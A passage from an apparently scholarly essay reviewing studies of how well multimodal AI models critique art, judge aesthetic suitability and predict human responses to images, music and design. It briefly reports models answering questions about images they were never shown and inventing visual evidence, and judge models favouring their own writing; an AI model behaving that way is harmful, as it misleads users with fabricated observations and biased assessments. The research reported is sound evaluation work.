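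The models could critique photographs they had not been shown because the posts contain a lot of information about them. One photographer wrote that the butterfly was out of focus and asked about the composition, so the text alone identified the subject and its main fault. Giving a model the wrong photograph made its critiques worse than giving it none, presumably because it discussed things that were not in the original. An experiment that only swapped photographs would therefore overestimate how much the models normally rely on them.

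The most capable models relied on the photograph most. Kimi-K2.6 gained 0.094 from having it and GPT-5.5 gained 0.072, while the small LLaVA model did slightly better without it. Kimi-K2.6 also correctly declined to write a critique for 11% of the posts that came without a photograph.

Many models answer questions about images they have not been given. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 did so more accurately when the prompt didn't mention that the image was missing than when it told the model to guess. A control without images should therefore keep the original wording, or it will underestimate what a model can do from the text alone. Questions can be written to pass such a control. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on 522 visual tasks and only 6.6% with the images or videos removed. Without them, it still invented evidence. When asked whether a musician could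 reach out and touch the director, it replied that the director was too far away.

### Similar topics, different remarks

People who critique a photograph tend to comment on only one or two things. Ghiasvand and colleagues used keyword lists to find which aspects each critique mentioned. About 48% of the human critiques mentioned composition and about 11% mentioned mood. With the main prompt, at least 97% of each model's critiques mentioned composition and at least 61% mentioned mood. The keywords missed some plainly worded human remarks, such as advice to pan left so that the butterfly faces the middle, so the real gap between people and models is probably smaller.

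This difference can explain the high embedding scores. A critique that covers everything shares topics with almost any other critique, while two people who each pick out a different fault may share none. Two critiques can also cover the same topic and disagree about it. Llama-3.2-11B praised the butterfly's central position, which both people quoted in the paper wanted to change.

The researchers therefore asked two people and four language models to rate how similar in substance a model's critique was to a person's, on a scale that included 1 (completely different), 2 (mostly different) and 5 (nearly identical). On 150 pairs of critiques, the people's average was 2.59 and the language models' averages ranged from 1.81 to 2.57.

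These ratings show that the embedding scores were misleading, but they do not establish that the models write unlike people, because nobody rated pairs of human critiques on this scale. Human critiques of the same photograph had so little in common on the other measures that raters might have called them mostly different too.

The same four language models also judged which critique in each pair would be more useful to the photographer. On average, they chose GPT-5.5's critique over the human one in 94% of pairs and Kimi-K2.6's in 92%. Their choices differed for the small models. For InternVL3-8B, the share ranged from 9% with Claude Opus 5 as the judge to 81% with GPT-4o.

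These results are consistent, because a critique can be useful without resembling someone else's. One photographer asked whether a night scene with a trailer was too dark. Two people said yes and one said no. Gemma-4-31B answered yes and GPT-5.5 answered no, but both suggested lightening the shadows slightly, as one of the people had. The small model Qwen2-VL-7B praised the mood but did not answer the question. A photographer could reasonably prefer the critique from Gemma-4-31B or GPT-5.5 to a one-line reply from a stranger.

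Some of the preference probably comes from the judges' biases. When the critiques had to be 30 to 60 words long, the average preference for GPT-5.5 fell from 94% to 86%. Models also tend to favour their own writing. GPT-5.5 preferred its own critiques 99% of the time, but Claude Opus 5, made by a different company, still preferred them 85% of the time. A bigger problem is that no human judged how useful the critiques were. The human critiques were also casual replies by volunteers, so the result is weak evidence of how the models compare with professional critics. The posts came from a collection published in 2022, so some models may have been trained on the comments they were compared with.

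### Changing one detail

If a critic's verdict rests on some feature of a picture, changing that feature should change the verdict. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AesCanvas* with questions about whether a picture suits a particular use. In one example, a designer wants an image for a Chinese Mid-Autumn Festival poster. The proposed picture has a full moon, bamboo and a tea scene, but its characters come from a Japanese game series and the room and props are Japanese in style. The right answer is that the picture is not an ideal choice.

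Claude Opus 5 answered 91.7% of the 301 questions correctly. Four models specialised for judging aesthetics scored between 18% and 30%, although always answering "no" would have been right for about 62% of the yes-or-no questions. These models accepted too many attractive pictures that did not fit the purpose.

The researchers then used an AI image generator to make altered versions of 36 pictures that were unsuitable for their stated use. They replaced the detail that made each one unsuitable and tried to keep everything else the same, so that the right answer changed from "no" to "yes". In one picture, they replaced Japanese clothing and tea things with Chinese ones and added mooncakes and a palace lantern. In another, they changed a governess's distressing letter to an open lesson book and had the children turn their attention to her.

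| Model | Changed from "no" to "yes" (correct) | Changed from "yes" to "no" (incorrect) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 2 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 11 | 1 | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 1 | 25.0% |
| ArtiMuse (aesthetic specialist) | 6 | 0 | 16.7% |
| ArtQuant (aesthetic specialist) | 3 | 2 | 2.8% |

The net score is the number of correct changes minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by 36. For GPT-5.2, that is (13 − 2) / 36, or 30.6%. Flipping a coin would produce about nine changes in each direction, for an average net score of zero. Always answering "yes" would also score zero. This matters for ArtiMuse, which was correct on about 97% of the altered pictures largely because it answered "yes" for 64 of all 72 pictures.

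The three general-purpose models clearly responded to the decisive details, but not reliably. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly rejected 86% of the originals but accepted only 39% of the altered versions. Some explanations repeated the story of the original work after the edit had removed the evidence for it, which suggests the models were partly relying on what they had learned about famous pictures. Some of the altered pictures may also have been debatable choices. The researchers checked that each edit had replaced the intended detail, but this does not guarantee that people would consider the altered picture suitable.

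In a separate check of 100 answers per model, two people judged whether the explanations identified the decisive detail and connected it with the intended use. They accepted the explanations for 79 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 83 correct answers, but for only 3 of ArtiMuse's 21. Some models can therefore often explain why their correct answers are right, while others write fluent explanations that have little to do with the reason. All these questions depend heavily on cultural knowledge, however, so a model could answer them well and still be poor at telling whether a line is graceful.

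### Guessing who wrote a critique

Arita, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts*, asked 60 visitors to a Japanese science event to read pairs of critiques of five paintings and say which of each pair a person had written. The visitors were right 51.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

GPT-4o wrote the machine critiques, using summaries of 15 theories of criticism and of the philosopher Noël Carroll's account of what critics do. The human critiques came from Smarthistory, an educational website where experts write about art. Both critiques were three paragraphs long for four of the paintings, and a single sentence each for Goya's portrait of the family of Carlos IV. The human sentence about the Goya was a famous joke, often attributed to the writer Théophile Gautier, that compares the picture to one of a grocer who has just won the lottery. Most visitors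 thought a machine had written it. Excluding this pair, visitors were right about which critique was human and which was machine-written 56.3% of the time.

The researchers' precautions to make the comparison fair may have removed the clues that readers needed. They left out paintings that GPT-4o could identify and replaced critiques that contained obvious factual errors. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the experts' critiques in the same format and delete anything a viewer could not infer from the painting, such as the artist's name and much of the history. These steps removed many of the model's mistakes and much of the experts' knowledge. When visitors explained their choices, knowledge and content made up 42% of their reasons, more than any other category.

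The experiment shows that GPT-4o could write about an unfamiliar painting in a way that ordinary readers found plausible. But identifying a critique's author is different from judging the critique, and in about a quarter of responses, visitors preferred the one they believed a machine had written.

### Failures of seeing and failures of feeling

Errors of perception often explain a model's bad critique more simply than its lack of feeling does. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects.

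Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and measured how often a model got all four right on four attempts each. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, this figure rose from 55% to 98% for mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% for vision. Longer reasoning may therefore do little to correct a model's misperceptions of a painting.

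The 73% figure does not measure how many errors in art criticism are perceptual, because the researchers chose questions that some model had already got wrong, and more than half of the questions included a picture. Still, even the best models sometimes fail at simple visual tasks, and *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses on another 2,876 questions that are easy for people. A lack of feeling does not explain why a model miscounts mugs, and it is equally irrelevant when a model calls a group portrait unbalanced because it has missed a figure on the left.

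One way to separate perception from judgement is to tell the model what is in the picture. Hu and colleagues did this with 100 of their questions about suitability. They gave models either the question alone or the question with the picture, a neutral description of the picture, or the same description with the decisive detail made explicit.

| Model | Question only | Picture | Neutral description | Description with decisive detail |
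|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 71% | 77% | 84% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 44% | 52% | 78% | 88% |
| ArtiMuse | 16% | 20% | 32% | 47% |

Qwen3.7-Plus did much better with a description than with the picture, so its main difficulty was probably extracting information from the picture. ArtiMuse was wrong more than half the time even when given the decisive detail in words, which suggests that it also had trouble using the information. These conclusions are tentative because whoever writes a description decides what is worth mentioning, which is part of the critic's job.

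A lack of feeling is also a poor explanation for ArtiMuse's misjudgements. When the decisive detail was stated, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right almost twice as often as ArtiMuse. Unless Gemini has feelings that ArtiMuse lacks, the difference must come from something else, such as knowledge or training. To attribute an error to a lack of feeling, researchers would need a system that described a work correctly, knew the relevant conventions, had plenty of practice, and still misapplied a word like "graceful", and none of these studies found one.

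### A fair test

To address the problems with these studies, a future test should use new, unpublished works, like the vase drawings proposed earlier as a test of Sibley's argument. It should include a control without images and pairs of works that differ in one feature. Experts should judge the critiques without knowing who wrote them.

Suppose an illustrator makes three versions of an ink drawing of a dancer. In version A, the raised arm continues the line of the back in one long curve. In version B, the elbow bends sharply and breaks the curve. Version C has the same arm as version A but a darker floor, to check that the critic does not react to just any change. Before the test, experienced viewers each see only one version and say whether the dancer looks graceful. The researchers keep the drawings only if nearly everyone calls the dancer graceful in A and C but not in B.

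The model receives each version in a separate conversation. It has to describe the raised arm, say whether the dancer is graceful, and give its reasons in no more than 60 words. Human critics do the same, but they see many other drawings between the two versions so that they are less likely to notice the pairs. The researchers score four things separately.

| What they score | How they score it |
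|---|---|
| Seeing | 1 if the critic describes the arm correctly in both A and B, otherwise 0 |
| Verdict | 1 if the critic calls only A graceful, −1 if only B, and 0 if the answer is the same for both |
| Stability | 1 if the verdict is right for A and B and the critic also calls C graceful, otherwise 0 |
| Reasons | 2 if they explain how the arm creates or spoils the grace, 1 if they only mention the arm, and 0 if they would fit either version |

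Keeping the scores separate helps to identify the cause of a failure. A model that calls both versions graceful may have missed the difference, describing the arm as curved in both, or it may have described the sharp elbow correctly and misjudged its effect. A model that describes the arm wrongly might still reach the right verdict, either by luck or because it is responding to something it cannot report, as some people with amusia seem to do with musical structure. Repeating the questions and using many pairs would help to distinguish these two explanations.

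In the control, the model gets the same requests without a drawing. Its input for A and B is then identical, so its verdict score should average zero. It might still earn points for its reasons by mentioning "the flowing line of the arm", which is a safe remark about a drawing of a dancer. The researchers should subtract those points from its score with the drawing.

The experts who score the reasons should also compare whole critiques by models and people. The critiques should be of similar length, and no AI system should have rewritten them. The experts should judge which critique is more accurate about the drawing and which would help the illustrator more, not guess which one a person wrote. Experts are expensive, so researchers may want a model to do some of the judging. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a compromise in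 which Claude Opus 4.5 scored critiques on five criteria and the researchers adjusted its overall scores to fit human ones. Such an adjustment can correct for a judge that is generally too generous, but it would not help much if the judge had misperceived the drawing.

A model would pass if, over many items by different artists, it did at least as well as experienced human critics. Passing would be strong evidence that it could apply aesthetic terms to new works and give good reasons for them. Sibley's insensitive man would probably fail. A pass would not refute the view that the competence is borrowed, because the panel's responses determine the right answers.

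Passing would not show whether a model has subjective experience, either. The scores depend only on what a critic writes, so a philosophical zombie would get the same marks as its conscious counterpart. Someone who already believes that only a being with feelings could pass will conclude that the model has feelings, but the test does not support that premise. Failing would not show that a model feels nothing, since many people love watching dance but could not say which line makes a dancer graceful.

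## Tests of whether machines predict what people feel about art

A photograph may make a viewer uneasy before she can say what is wrong with it. If such feelings shape how people judge art, a system that feels nothing might describe works correctly and still misjudge the ones that affect people most. Researchers can look for such errors by asking models to predict how people will respond.

A model might predict that people will give a photograph of a sunset over a beach an average of 7 out of 9 for beauty. It might also predict that one viewer, who is tired of sunsets, will give it a 3. Neither prediction implies that the model likes or dislikes the photograph.

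### Predicting the average rating

Networks that have only learned to recognise objects can help to predict how people feel about pictures. In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) recorded the internal activity of 180 vision networks, including 72 trained for object recognition, as they processed images. For each network, they fitted a formula predicting people's average ratings from this activity, then tested it on images they had left out. The table gives the average correlations for the 72 object-recognition networks and, for comparison, how well one person's ratings matched the average of everyone else's.

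| What people rated | Network and group average | One person and everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 900 images | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Arousal (how stirring the image was), same images | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Pleasantness, same images | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Beauty, another 562 images | 0.67 | 0.46 |

The networks did less well on pleasantness than these averages suggest. About 83% of individuals were closer to the group than the typical network was, but a minority with unusual tastes lowered the human average.

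Conwell and colleagues call the networks "affectless" because they have no bodily states and do not deliberate. The study shows that the features a network uses to recognise objects carry a lot of information about how people will feel. But the formulas came from people's ratings, so the study does not show that a network could discover what people find beautiful without learning from anyone's response. The result is what one would expect if the competence is borrowed, though the networks needed to borrow fairly little.

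An average also depends on who gave the ratings. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examined a program that developers use to choose attractive pictures for training image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The ratings behind it came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. A program that predicts that group's average well may still predict poorly what other people enjoy.

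### Beauty and sensations in the body

In *Bodily sensations, emotions, and personality traits in the aesthetic experience*, Washizu, Abe and colleagues (2025) showed 511 people in Japan 18 everyday photographs each, from a set of 347. For each photograph, participants clicked on an outline of a body to show where they felt something. They then rated the photograph's beauty and pleasantness and their own arousal from 1 to 9, and chose the three emotions they felt most strongly from a list of 32.

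In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash similar questions about the same photographs. All three models were leading in mid-2025 but are now old.

The models' average beauty ratings rose and fell with people's, but were more than a point higher. On the line that best fits the results, a photograph that people rated 5 would get about 6.2 from the models. The models' average was closer to a typical person's rating than another person's rating was, but an average has an advantage in such comparisons. If two people rate a photograph 3 and 7, a model's rating of 5 is two points from each of theirs, which are four points apart. The average human rating was closer to individuals' ratings than the models' ratings were.

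Abe and colleagues then checked which emotions and sensations were associated with beauty. They ran each model in two settings, so there were six sets of machine responses. In one setting, they averaged several varied answers.

| Response | As people's beauty ratings rose | As models' beauty ratings rose |
|---|---|---|
| Joy, admiration, satisfaction | Rose | Rose |
| Disgust, anxiety, disappointment | Fell | Fell |
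| Awe, entrancement | No significant change | Rose strongly in all six sets |
| Craving | No significant change | Fell for GPT-4o, rose for the other two |
| Surprise, sympathy | Fell | Rose or did not change |
| Sensation in the upper abdomen | Rose strongly | Did not rise in most sets |
| Sensation in the hands and feet | No significant change | Fell strongly in most sets |

The models also connected arousal with sensations in many parts of the body, whereas people connected it only with the lower abdomen.

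The result for awe looks like a mistake someone might make after learning about beauty from books. Abe and colleagues suggest that people associate awe partly with fear, while the models may have learned from writing on aesthetics to link it closely with beauty. Everyday photographs probably inspire little awe, so a model that predicted the kind of awe people feel in front of a cathedral would be wrong.

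Abe and colleagues propose several explanations for the results on bodily sensations. The models have no bodies, and people write little about sensations inside their own bodies and describe them inconsistently. Developers may also have trained the models to avoid reporting such sensations. Anthropic's published principles for Claude included one that favoured the response "least likely to imply that you have a body".

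Differences in method may explain some of the gap too. People clicked on a picture, while the models gave numbers for seven named body parts. Washizu and colleagues say the region connected with beauty contains the heart and lungs, and they usually call it the chest, but Abe and colleagues call it the upper abdomen. If the models' instructions said "upper abdomen", a model that associated beauty with a quickening heartbeat had no obvious place to record it. The researchers also converted the answers into shares of the total, so a larger share for the head left less for the hands and feet.

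Even if the models were wrong about bodily sensations, they ranked the photographs by beauty much as people did. Washizu and colleagues found that people who were more aware of signals from inside their bodies reported more sensations but did not give higher beauty ratings. Perhaps the sensations accompany judgements of beauty but have little effect on them, at least for everyday photographs. One could test this by checking whether the models' beauty ratings were least accurate for the photographs that produced the strongest sensations.

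### Predicting one person's taste

The same three researchers also built a system that interviews people about their taste. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026), 30 people in their twenties, 25 of them men, rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. A language model then asked each person 35 questions, including what stories they liked in pictures and whether an image had ever given them goosebumps.

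The system's vision network learned to predict the person's ratings from the photographs. Separately, a language model used the interview to propose features that might explain the ratings, such as how strongly a picture suggests solitude. A second language model scored every photograph for each feature, and a simple formula predicted the ratings from these scores alone. The researchers gave the formula's worst errors to the first language model so that it could propose more features. A final program combined the feature scores with the vision network's prediction.

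For each person, the researchers tested the system on 45 photographs it had not trained on. Its predictions were off by 0.549 points on average, compared with 0.561 for the vision network alone, a statistically significant improvement of only 2.3%. For the 59 photographs that people gave the top rating, the improvement averaged 21%.

Five other participants also tried to predict each person's ratings, after studying 255 of the ratings and a summary of the interview. On average, they did worse than every automated method. The table shows how often each method beat the best of the five.

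| Method | Wins, out of 30 people |
|---|---|
| System with interview | 22 |
| Vision network alone | 22 |
| GPT-5, given 12 rated examples | 16 |
| The person's own ratings, more than two weeks later | 14 |
| Average rating by the other 29 participants | 8 |

Human predictors tended to err towards their own taste, so someone who loved a photograph would overestimate how much the other person liked it. Feeling can therefore make a person worse at predicting someone else's response, and a system with no taste of its own would not have this bias.

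The system also predicted people's first ratings better than their own later ratings did. This could happen even if it knew no more about their taste than they did, because a person's mood affects both of her ratings but not the system's prediction. Suppose a viewer is equally likely to give a photograph 2, 3 or 4. A system that always predicts 3 will be wrong by 0.67 points on average, while two of her own ratings will differ by an average of 0.89.

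Abe and colleagues say that some preferences may be impossible to put into words, and that capturing them may require information about bodily sensation. They add that any error that remains as systems improve might reflect something irreducibly unique in human aesthetic experience, though some of it would reflect people's inconsistency. Leaving out the interview raised the system's error by only 0.003, to 0.552. Perhaps people could not say what they liked, or their ratings had already revealed most of it.

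*Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) similarly found that giving models details about individual viewers had small and inconsistent effects on how well they predicted those viewers' emotions. The models captured broad patterns but sometimes missed nuances, and newer models did better.

Predicting a listener's response to music seems harder. Liessens Dujardin and Miao (2026), in *MusicTwins*, trained an audio-processing model to answer questions as particular Reddit users would. Most of the music was classical. The model had a profile of each user and a searchable collection of the user's past comments. Another language model scored how closely its answers agreed with what the user had written. Training raised the score from 45.5 to 56.7 out of 100 on 600 questions about ten users who were not in the training data.

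Some questions required the model to listen to a recording and work out the user's response from the general profile, with no comment that gave the answer. On those, its score rose from 31.5 to 40.7, which is about 2.6 on the judge's scale from 1 to 5. The low score is hard to interpret without knowing how well a friend of the user would have done. Liessens Dujardin and Miao used no more than 30 seconds of each recording in training, which is too short for many of the effects that move people in a symphony.

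### The Visual Aesthetic Sensitivity Test

Psychologists devised the Visual Aesthetic Sensitivity Test in the 1970s to measure how well people notice what makes a design good. It has 50 pairs of abstract pictures, which are alike except that one picture in each pair contains deliberate design faults. The right answer is the one without them. In the original study, adults averaged about 70% correct and children about 60%.

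In 2025, Yao and Qiu gave the test to five small multimodal models in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Have Good Taste?* Each model went through all the pairs five times, with the request worded differently each time. The models were right in 49.5% of the 1,180 responses that contained a clear choice, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-VL-8B | 54.2% |
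| Idefics2-8B | 53.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.1% |
| Gemma-3n-E2B | 46.8% |
| Moondream2 | 45.2% |

Scores for individual wordings ranged from 35.7% to 65.9%. This range is not much wider than chance would produce, since a model guessing on 50 pairs would usually score between 36% and 64%.

Yao and Qiu attribute the models' poor results to a lack of sensory and bodily experience, but the test cannot establish this. A model that fails to detect a small difference between two abstract shapes will also score about 50%. They asked for descriptions in four of the five wordings but scored only the choices. Checking whether the descriptions mentioned the altered part would have helped to distinguish failures to detect the difference from failures to judge it well.

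There are also reasons to doubt that the test measures taste. The people who made the pictures decided which version was better, and even the best human scores are only about 80%. The original instructions asked people to choose the more harmonious picture, which may not be the one they prefer. An artist who enjoys deliberate imbalance could understand both designs and still score low. The human averages date from 1979, and Yao and Qiu acknowledge that tastes may have changed since.

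Results from larger and newer models suggest that the failure was partly due to the models' limited abilities. *AUV-Bench* (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on app and website designs. They could often tell which version of a design somebody had made worse, but the best model identified both the design principle it violated and the location of the problem only 24.7% of the time. A person can also sense that a layout is wrong without knowing why, so the low figure is not evidence that the models lack feeling.

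### Having a preference

A market researcher who hates pop music can be very good at predicting hits. Someone with a preference would also tend to make the same choice when nothing important had changed, and would act on the preference when nobody was asking. For example, she might replay one song and skip another.

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Machine Taste*, studied models' preferences in K-pop using 373 songs and 278 music videos by 14 girl groups. They gave models two songs by the same group, or two of its videos without sound, and asked which was better. They presented each pair in both orders and turned the choices into rankings.

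This method produces a ranking even if a model has no preference, because the model must always choose. The models were also instructed to act as experienced critics and devoted fans of the group, so their choices may imitate what a fan would say.

The song rankings were not very stable. Each of the three models had a version that reasoned before answering and one that did not. The two versions' rankings correlated at 0.43 on average for the larger MOSS model, but only 0.02 for the smaller one and −0.09 for Qwen3-Omni. One version of the smaller MOSS model ranked aespa's "Hold On Tight" second among the group's songs, and the other ranked it last. The versions differ in training, which makes them somewhat different models, but these results give little support to the idea that either model family has a settled taste in music.

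Models agreed much more about videos than about songs. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement among the 28 versions tested on videos ranged from 0.47 to 0.77, depending on the group. Among the six tested on songs, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.43, and six unrelated rankings would average about 0.17. The models may agree about videos because they learned similar things about what people consider well made. Even a stable preference would not have to involve feeling, since a chess program consistently prefers some moves to others and few people think it enjoys them.

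In an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth, *Toward an Account of Visual Aesthetic Experience in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Saridede (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to rate 100 artworks, half of them made by AI. The models rated works more highly when they took them to be human-made, especially for worth, profundity and intention. Information about authorship affected Gemini's ratings the most. Whether a work depicted something recognisable affected the ratings more strongly and consistently than its supposed authorship did.

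The effect of authorship may be justified. Intention depends on who made a picture, and on Walton's theory the artist's intentions help determine the category in which we should judge it. The effect is harder to justify for beauty if the picture looks the same either way. In both cases, the models probably learned from people that human work deserves more credit, so the thesis is better evidence of attitudes learned from people than of independent taste.

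### Missing feeling or missing data

When a model's prediction differs from what people report, one explanation is that people consult a feeling the model lacks. Other possible explanations are that the model had too few examples of the relevant responses or failed to detect something in the work.

Results for songs support the second kind of explanation. *MuseCritic* (2026) tested models on 200 songs that experts had rated for five aesthetic qualities. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote coherent critiques, but its ratings had an average squared error of 1.31, compared with 0.23 for a model trained on experts' ratings of other songs. These correspond to typical errors of about 1.1 and 0.5 points. Training on experts' ratings removed most of the error, and it is implausible that it did so by giving the model feelings. But the ratings came from people, so someone who thinks feeling is necessary could reply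 that the model still depends on listeners who feel.

An experiment with people who have musical anhedonia but perceive music normally could distinguish these explanations. A composer would write 100 short piano pieces, and a panel of listeners would rate their beauty while sensors recorded heart rate and sweating. The researchers would label a piece "stirring" if listeners with stronger bodily responses gave it higher ratings.

 

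Models, ordinary listeners, and people with musical anhedonia would then study 60 of the pieces with the panel's ratings and try to predict its average ratings of the other 40. They would also answer simple questions about the sound, such as whether the opening melody returns.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model gives wrong answers about the sound of the pieces it misjudges | Weak perception |
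| The model's errors fall to the level of ordinary listeners' after it trains on more rated pieces | Missing data |
| The model and the people with musical anhedonia both misjudge mainly the stirring pieces, ordinary listeners do not, and more examples do not help | Missing feeling |
| People with musical anhedonia predict as well as ordinary listeners, but the model does not | Something other than a lack of musical pleasure |

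The researchers would need to give the people with musical anhedonia extra practice first, since they may have listened to less music.

If the third result occurred, the researchers could retrain the model on the panel's heart-rate and sweating data for the 60 practice pieces. Abe and colleagues suggest collecting bodily data on a large scale for a similar purpose. If the extra data removed the errors, the model had lacked information about bodily responses, which sensors can supply. If the errors remained, there would be a stronger case that the model made them because it lacks feeling, although a philosophical zombie, which also lacks feeling, could use its own reactions to predict just as well.
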